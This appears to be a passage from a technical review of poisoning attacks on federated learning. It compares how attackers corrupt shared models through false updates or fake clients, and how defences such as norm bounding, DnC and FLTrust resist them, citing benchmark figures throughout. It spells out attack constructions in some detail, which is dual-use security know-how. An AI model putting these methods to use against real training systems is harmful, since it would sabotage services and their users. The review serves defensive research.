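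The attacker could hijack phones instead, but would have to evade anti-malware software and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone who managed this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or demanding ransoms. An insider at the app's maker might reach enough devices, but would probably also control the server, which these attacks assume is honest.

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.01% of clients for attacks that alter parameters, because these require breaking into each device, and 0.1% for data poisoning, which doesn't. They base these limits on surveys of the field and discussions among specialists, not on counts of compromised devices. For Gboard, the limits would still amount to 100,000 and 1 million phones.

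They then simulated cross-device learning with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 25 or 50 in each round. The data were handwritten characters (FEMNIST), CIFAR-10 images and shopping records (Purchase). With plain averaging, their introduction gives these accuracies:

| Data | No attack | False parameters, 0.01% of clients | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 73.4% | 81.4% |
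| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 76.4% | 85.3% |

The FEMNIST figures conflict with the same paper's results section, which reports losses of about 2 points from false parameters and about 5 from poisoned data. With MultiKrum, the trimmed mean or norm bounding, losses were at most 1 point when these shares of clients were compromised, and under 1 point in most tests even at 1%.

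Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their evidence is much better for the robust rules than for averaging. They also argue that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a commercial service, yet two of the losses from false parameters in the table are at least that large.

### Why one client did not ruin the average

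Shejwalkar and colleagues say their simulations contradict the belief that a single compromised client can stop training when the server averages the clients' updates. Blanchard and colleagues' proof about averaging still holds, but it concerns a round in which the compromised client takes part, and in those simulations that rarely happens.

On FEMNIST, the server picks 50 clients in each of 500 training rounds. If 0.01% of all clients are compromised, it picks a compromised one about once every 200 rounds. The attacker can multiply a false update by as much as $10^{20}$, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the global model learns nothing more once the server averages in such an update. But they record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so what it learned before the attack still counts. An operator would get that accuracy only by saving earlier models and noticing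 the damage.

The result also depends on selecting few clients per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that deployed systems may select up to 5,000. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, the chance of selecting at least one of them in a round of that size is $1-0.9999^{5000}$, or about 39%, and training with a plain average would probably fail within a few rounds.

### Norm bounding

Norm bounding prevents this kind of failure at almost no cost. The server looks at each client's update $\mathbf{u}_i$, the difference between the local model and the global model it started from. If the update is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the server shrinks it to length $\tau$, and then averages as usual:

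$$\mathbf{u}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \mathbf{u}_i \rVert}\right)$$

In a round of 50 clients, one bad client can then contribute at most $\tau/50$ to the average, however large an update it sends. Honest clients in later rounds can undo a change that small.

With norm bounding, the server checks each update separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of clients. MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, so its work grows with the square of that number. Norm bounding also didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10 divided unevenly among 1,000 clients, it matched the mean's accuracy of 86.6%, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum 46.9%.

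Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm bounding protected about as well as the more complex rules when a realistic share of clients was compromised, and better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST when that share was 10%. However, it lacks the kind of proven guarantee that Krum and the trimmed mean have, and small malicious changes can add up over many rounds. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, norm bounding lost some accuracy, though less than 5%, while MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost none.

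### Banks and hospitals

Fang and colleagues' set-up, in which 100 clients all take part in every round, resembles cross-silo learning, where the clients are organizations, more than a phone app. Controlling 20 clients would mean controlling 20 banks or hospitals, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider implausible. The attacker would need access to professionally maintained systems throughout training, whereas stealing data requires only brief access. Member organizations that cheated would risk breach of contract or prosecution.

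Fang et al. therefore tested only poisoned data from the organizations' own customers, with 50 organizations, and found no effect even with plain averaging. They did not test false parameters in this setting. Their argument is convincing for outside hackers but weaker for a dishonest member of a small group, because one bank in a consortium of ten is already 10% of the clients.

### Fake clients and attackers that do not communicate

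An attacker may be able to add fake clients instead of hijacking real phones. Fang and colleagues had already argued that an attacker could add enough of them to make up a large share of the total. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) built an attack that uses fake clients. They point out that one computer can run many emulated Android phones, which costs far less than breaking into real ones.

A fake client has no real data and sees only the global models that the server sends it. The attacker picks a model $\mathbf{w}'$ with random parameters, which is no better than guessing, and in every round each fake client sends the update

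$$\lambda(\mathbf{w}'-\mathbf{w}_{Re})$$

where $\mathbf{w}_{Re}$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number, by default a million. The target never changes, so the pushes from different rounds add up.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients and divided their two image datasets using Fang and colleagues' scheme, again with $p=0.5$. With plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. With the trimmed mean, 100 fake clients cut accuracy on Purchase by 32%, and 250 cut it by 49%. Selecting only 1% of clients per round made little difference, because fake clients still made up the same share of those selected, on average.

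Norm bounding helped only partly. Cao and Gong combined it with the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, again with 100 fake clients. Accuracy was 0.85 without an attack, and at most 0.68 under attack at any threshold they tried. A lower threshold limited the fake updates more but also shrank the honest ones.

These results don't refute Shejwalkar and colleagues, who assume that the operator already keeps fake clients out. They argue that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix its checks on devices before using federated learning. Fake phones are cheap, but matching 10% of Gboard's installations would take 100 million of them, and Cao and Gong did not try to register any with a real service. The share of clients an attacker can control depends on the operator's checks and the size of the system, so a new app with 1,000 users and no checks is in far more danger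 than Gboard.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, also doubt that fake clients would get past such checks, and return to assuming hijacked devices. They accept that coordinating a large botnet is impractical. Controlling 20% of a million clients would take 200,000 devices, and regular contact with a command server could expose them all. In their attack, the devices never communicate and are coordinated only by carrying the same malware. On each device, the malware computes an honest update, then shifts it in a harmful direction chosen in advance. It uses the global models it has received so far to estimate how large the shift can be.

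Mouri and colleagues report that XFED bypassed eight defences, five of them Byzantine-robust aggregation rules, and did more damage than six earlier attacks across six datasets. They describe it as the first model poisoning attack without collusion, although Cao and Gong's fake clients also don't need to communicate during training once they share the same $\mathbf{w}'$.

XFED removes the need to coordinate the compromised devices, but the attacker still has to infect them. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware that spread quietly, such as the Android trojans Triada and Joker, as evidence that mass infection is possible. None of their examples is an attack on federated learning, and none shows that such malware could reach 20% of a deployed system's clients.

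## Defences proposed in response, and the stronger attacks that tested them

### Testing each client's model before using it

Fang and colleagues proposed two defences, adapted from methods for removing poisoned examples from training data. Both require the server to hold a small validation set of labelled examples. For each client, the server computes the next global model with and without that client's local model and tests both versions on the validation set. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) scores the client by the error rate with its model minus the error rate without it. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) does the same with the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The server discards the $c$ local models with the highest scores and applies its usual robust rule to the rest. A combined version discards any model that either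 method would reject.

Fang and colleagues tested these defences with logistic regression on MNIST, using 100 validation images. The attacker had partial knowledge and controlled 20 of 100 clients. These are the error rates when each rule faces the attack designed for it:

| Defence | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
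| Attack, ERR | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Attack, LFR | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Attack, both | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

LFR completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean and the median. ERR probably did worse because one client in 100 rarely changes the model's answer on any of 100 images, while the loss is sensitive to much smaller changes. ERR even raised the median's error rate, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the server discarding honest models. They also warn that both defences slow learning from new data, because an honest client with unusual data can look malicious.

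Neither defence protected Krum, probably because the attack's 20 false models are almost identical. If the server leaves out the one that Krum selected, Krum selects a near copy, and the global model hardly changes. Leaving out an honest model usually changes nothing either. Every client therefore scores close to zero, and the server has little basis for choosing which models to discard.

### Two attacks from early 2019

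Later studies compare the 2020 attack with two earlier ones. In one of these, *A Little Is Enough*, Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg hid false values among the honest ones. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values and sends $\mu+z\sigma$. The attacker chooses the largest $z$ for which the false values and the honest values beyond them still form a majority.

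With 20 of 100 clients compromised, the attacker needs 31 honest values farther out than its own, which gives a $z$ of about 0.29 if the values are normally distributed. The median then moves by $0.29\sigma$, almost as far as the $0.32\sigma$ that Fang and colleagues' attack achieves with values outside the honest range. Staying within that range weakens the attack more against the trimmed mean, which shifts by about $0.10\sigma$, compared with $0.42\sigma$ under Fang and colleagues' attack.

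*Fall of Empires* (March 2019), by Cong Xie, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta, exploited a gap in many robustness proofs. These proofs limit the distance between the server's result and the true gradient, but training makes progress only if the two also point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their inner product is positive. When the true gradient is small, a vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way. In the paper's attack, called inner product manipulation, each compromised client sends the sum of the honest gradients multiplied by a small negative number, to reverse the direction of the server's result.

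This resembles directed deviation, except that the attacker does not fit the false gradients to a particular aggregation rule. Because of that difference, Xie and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2020 paper, later described the 2020 attack as the first optimization-based framework that an attacker can adapt to any aggregation rule.

### Tuning the size and direction of the push

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), put such attacks into one general form. The attacker averages the honest updates they know to get $\nabla^b$, then sends

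$$\nabla^m=\nabla^b+\gamma\nabla^p$$

from every compromised client. Here $\nabla^p$ is a harmful direction and $\gamma$ is how far to go in it. The aim is to move the server's result as far as possible from $\nabla^b$. Optimizing both at once is hard, so the attacker fixes the direction and searches for the best $\gamma$.

The search starts with a large $\gamma$ and lowers it until the attack works. It then raises and lowers $\gamma$ in ever smaller steps to find the largest value the rule accepts. By contrast, Fang and colleagues' search against Krum stops at the first value that works.

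Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried pushing malicious updates in three directions: against the average honest update, against only its signs, and downwards on every parameter in proportion to how much the honest updates vary on it. On CIFAR-10 with MultiKrum, the third direction reduced accuracy by 36.8 points, while the other two reduced it by 14.2 and 16.3. On MNIST with Krum, pushing against the average update improved accuracy by 4.7 points. An attacker who controls 20 clients can choose a direction by using those clients' data to simulate a small federation, with 20 honest clients and 4 malicious ones, and seeing which direction does the most harm. The most harmful direction in the simulation was also the most harmful in the real system.

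An attacker who does not know the aggregation rule can use the Min-Max attack instead. It takes the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies

$$\max_i\lVert\nabla^m-\nabla_i\rVert\le\max_{i,j}\lVert\nabla_i-\nabla_j\rVert$$

where $\nabla_i$ and $\nabla_j$ are honest updates. The false update is then no farther from any honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A stricter version, Min-Sum, limits the sum of squared distances.

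The table gives the attack impact, in percentage points, for an attacker who has full knowledge and controls 20% of the clients. AlexNet is an image-recognition network.

| Data | Rule | Fang and colleagues | *A Little Is Enough* | Tuned to the rule | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Trimmed mean | 15.8 | 22.8 | 45.8 | 41.6 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Krum | 21.8 | 9.9 | 43.6 | 17.4 |
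| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 1.8 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| MNIST | Krum | 20.5 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 0.1 |
| Purchase | Trimmed mean | 1.8 | 2.3 | 23.4 | 16.9 |

The 1.8-point effect on MNIST is much smaller than the one Fang and colleagues reported, where the trimmed mean's error rate rose from 0.06 to 0.23. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr gave every client similar data, a condition in which they note the 2020 attack does poorly. They also measured the best global model from any round, whereas Fang and colleagues normally used the last one.

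*A Little Is Enough* did more damage to the trimmed mean than the 2020 attack, although its shift in a single round should be smaller. This may be because its shifts are more consistent across rounds. It adds $z\sigma$, and a standard deviation is never negative, so it pushes every parameter the same way in every round. The direction that worked best on CIFAR-10 against every rule except Krum has the same property. The 2020 attack recomputes the sign of each parameter's shift every round and often reverses it.

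### Why they called ERR and LFR broken

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also attacked ERR and LFR, which they call "fundamentally broken". The attacker sends enormous updates. If the server computes its test models with MultiKrum, the rule rejects all of these updates. Leaving out any single update, false or honest, then barely changes the test model. All clients get nearly the same score, so the defences fail to remove some of the enormous updates. In an experiment with the trimmed mean as the underlying rule, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.1% to 11.9%.

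The argument about the scores is sound, but enormous updates make the global model collapse only if the server then takes a plain average of the remaining updates. Fang and colleagues' original design applies the robust rule again instead, and a trimmed mean that still discards the 20 highest and 20 lowest values would remove the enormous updates. Their design does share the weakness already seen with Krum, where another false model can take the place of one that is removed.

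### Looking for the direction of greatest disagreement

In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), the server picks a random subset of the parameters, 10,000 in most of the experiments, because using all of them would take too much computation. It subtracts the average update and uses singular value decomposition to find the direction $v$ along which the updates vary most. Each client's score is the square of its update's distance from the average along $v$. The server discards the clients with the highest scores and averages the remaining updates. It can repeat the scoring with other random subsets and keep only the clients that are never discarded.

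The method works because a group of clients pushing the same way creates a direction of unusually large variation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of malicious updates and $\sigma^2$ a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr prove that $v$ separates most malicious updates from most honest ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least

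$$\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

With 20% malicious updates, this distance is about $5.5\sigma$. Fang and colleagues' partial-knowledge attack on the trimmed mean puts each false value at least $3\sigma$ from the estimated honest mean for that parameter. Over 10,000 parameters, this adds up to a distance of at least $300\sigma$, if the honest noise is independent across parameters.

When clients had similar data, the 2020 attack reduced DnC's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed an attack specifically against DnC, in which the attacker knows everything except which parameters the server will sample. It reduced accuracy by 6.1 points. The strongest attack on the best earlier defence reduced accuracy by 36.8 points.

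DnC did much worse on FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting and honest updates already point in many directions. An attacker who knew the honest updates cut accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. The strongest attack without that knowledge cut it by 12.7 points.

### Trusted data, memory and mixing

FLTrust (2020) gives the server a reference point. Its designers are Xiaoyu Cao, Minghong Fang and Neil Gong, who also worked on the 2020 attack, and Jia Liu. The server collects a small clean dataset and in every round trains on it to produce its own update, $\mathbf{g}_0$. The trust score of client $i$, whose update is $\mathbf{g}_i$, is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative:

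$$S_i=\max\left(0,\frac{\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_0}{\lVert\mathbf{g}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}_0\rVert}\right)$$

The server rescales every update to the length of $\mathbf{g}_0$ and averages them with the trust scores as weights. An update at 60 degrees to the server's gets a weight of 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets none. FLTrust should give no weight to $-\lambda\mathbf{s}$, the false update that Fang and colleagues use against Krum, as long as the server's own update mostly agrees with the signs in $\mathbf{s}$.

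Zhang and colleagues tested FLTrust against attacks that included the 2020 attack. When they raised the share of compromised clients on MNIST from 10% to 48%, FLTrust's average accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point and Krum's by about 35. FLTrust can work without an honest majority, but it requires clean data that resemble the clients' data. Such data may be difficult to collect in the private settings for which companies use federated learning.

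Centered clipping, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, uses the previous round as the reference. Each client sends its momentum $\mathbf{x}_i$, a running average of its recent gradients, and the server updates its previous result $\mathbf{v}$ to

$$\mathbf{v}+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{v})\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{v}\rVert}\right)$$

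This resembles norm bounding, but the server limits how far each client can be from the last result rather than the length of its update. Momentum averages out much of the noise in honest gradients, so an attacker has less room to hide a small, repeated bias.

Bucketing, from *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, deals with honest clients whose data differ. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group and gives the averages to a rule such as Krum. The averages resemble one another more than the individual updates do, but one bad client can corrupt its group's average. With 100 clients, 20 of them bad, groups of two give 50 averages, of which at most 20 are bad, and Krum's guarantee still holds. Groups of three give about 33 averages, too few for the guarantee if 20 are bad. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr combined DnC with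 an earlier version of this idea on FEMNIST, the worst loss of accuracy caused by an attacker who did not know the honest updates rose from 12.7 points to 79.1.

### An attack that keeps its direction

PoisonedFL, which Xie and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, relies on consistency between training rounds. The attacker controls only fake clients and sees only the global models the server sends out. Before training, the attacker chooses $+1$ or $-1$ at random for each parameter and keeps this list of signs, $\mathbf{s}$, until the end. The signs define a direction unrelated to the learning task. The attack works because moving a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it.

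In round $t$, every fake client sends

$$\lambda^t\,\mathbf{v}^t\odot\mathbf{s}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies parameter by parameter, $\mathbf{v}^t$ sets the relative sizes of the changes and $\lambda^t$ sets their overall size. To make the sizes look genuine, the attacker takes the last change in the global model, subtracts an estimate of the fake clients' contribution, and copies the relative sizes of what remains. The overall size is a multiple of the length of that last change, starting at eight times.

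The attacker then checks whether the server is filtering out the fake updates by counting how many parameters have moved in the direction of $\mathbf{s}$ over the last 50 rounds. If the attack has no effect, about half should match by chance. With 10,000 parameters, about 5,117 matches are enough to conclude, at the 1% significance level, that the attack has an effect. If there are fewer, the attacker multiplies the size by 0.7 and tries again.

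Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets, against plain averaging and eight defences, including FLTrust, MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and norm bounding. They used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The attack raised the error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model was about as bad as random guessing or worse. In most combinations it did more damage than earlier attacks, even though some of those had access to every genuine client's update.

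Consistency also helps against FLDetector, a defence that looks for clients whose updates change unpredictably between rounds. Xie and colleagues also tested a defence that looks for clients that repeat the same signs, and found that an attacker can evade it by flipping a small random part of $\mathbf{s}$ each round, with little loss of effect. The main limitation is that fake clients make up a sixth of the total, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for a large service.

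### Why a 2025 benchmark ranks the attacks differently

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested each pairing under two training methods, with data either similar or uneven across clients, for 2,040 settings in all. Eight of the attacks were untargeted model poisoning. Fang et al.'s attack was among the strongest of these on CIFAR-10, where it reduced average accuracy across the defences from 71.2% to 50.5%, while Min-Max and Min-Sum each reduced it to 65.7%. On MNIST it ranked sixth of the eight.

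Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's largest impacts came from attacks tuned to a known aggregation rule. The benchmark leaves these out and, of their attacks, includes just Min-Max and Min-Sum, so its CIFAR-10 result only seems to contradict their findings. Even in their 2021 results, the 2020 attack did more damage than Min-Max to Krum on CIFAR-10.

Averaging over many defences also favours attacks that send large false updates. Min-Max keeps its updates within the range of honest clients' updates, which helps it pass a strict filter but limits the damage it can do against a weak one. By this measure, the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 was random noise, which cut average accuracy to 50.3% but did almost no harm in Fang and colleagues' tests on MNIST. Uneven client data explain only part of the gap between Min-Max and the 2020 attack. With similar client data and one gradient step per round, average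 accuracy was still 53.3% under the 2020 attack and 67.1% under Min-Max.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2020 attack with the tuned 2021 attack against the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST. With the most uneven data, accuracy was 59% under the 2020 attack and 51% under the 2021 attack. Tuning therefore still helped when the attacker knew the aggregation rule, but this 8-point gap was much smaller than the 30 points on CIFAR-10 in 2021.

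The benchmark's averages for the defences, over the eight model poisoning attacks, are as follows:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Centered clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |

Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than the plain mean on MNIST. The mean is still unsafe, because several of these attacks keep their updates small to evade robust rules, and a larger update would ruin an average. FLTrust was the most robust when clients' data differed. With one gradient step per round on MNIST, uneven data reduced its average accuracy from 95.4% to 88.3% and DnC's from 95.1% to 66.1%.

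### Weak tests and a new defence

Khan and colleagues argue that many defences look strong because their designers test them under easy conditions. Of the 50 defence papers they surveyed, about 30% used only MNIST, about half gave clients similar data, and about 40% tested only simple attacks such as label flipping or random noise. Only 24% simulated cross-device learning.

Some of these criticisms also apply to the 2020 paper, though the evidence is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that when clients take more than one gradient step per round, training on MNIST finishes in about 50 rounds, which gives the 2020 attack little time to work. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 96% with the trimmed mean and 20% of clients compromised. On CIFAR-10, the attack still reduced accuracy by as much as 50 percentage points.

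Fang and colleagues' way of dividing the data, however, makes the attack look weaker. It gives all clients nearly the same amount of data, and clients in the same group get a similar mix of classes. Khan and colleagues compared it with a Dirichlet split, which varies both the amount of data and the mix from client to client. At the most uneven settings on Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean's accuracy under the 2020 attack was 75% with Fang and colleagues' division and 59% with the Dirichlet split.

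Khan and colleagues recommend testing every defence against an attack designed for it. They designed one for FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. In their attack, malicious clients made the same prediction and added a deviation about as large as honest clients' deviations. FLDetector missed malicious clients in all but one of the combinations they tried, and in some it also removed honest clients.

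*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defends against attackers who poison some rounds and behave honestly in others. It requires the server to know that at least two clients are honest. The server reduces all updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most, then groups nearby updates, using the distances between the known honest clients' updates to decide what counts as near. A small generator network adds artificial points at the edge of the honest group, which can connect it to honest outliers that the server would otherwise discard. The server then groups the updates again, drops the artificial points and averages the real updates in the honest group.

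The method does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and it outperformed the defences it was compared with in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news-recommendation dataset. However, its threat model assumes attackers who do not know the aggregation rule, and they are easier to defend against than the informed attacker of the 2020 paper. An update can also resemble honest updates in two dimensions and differ in the others. The proof bounds the square of this hidden difference, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters.
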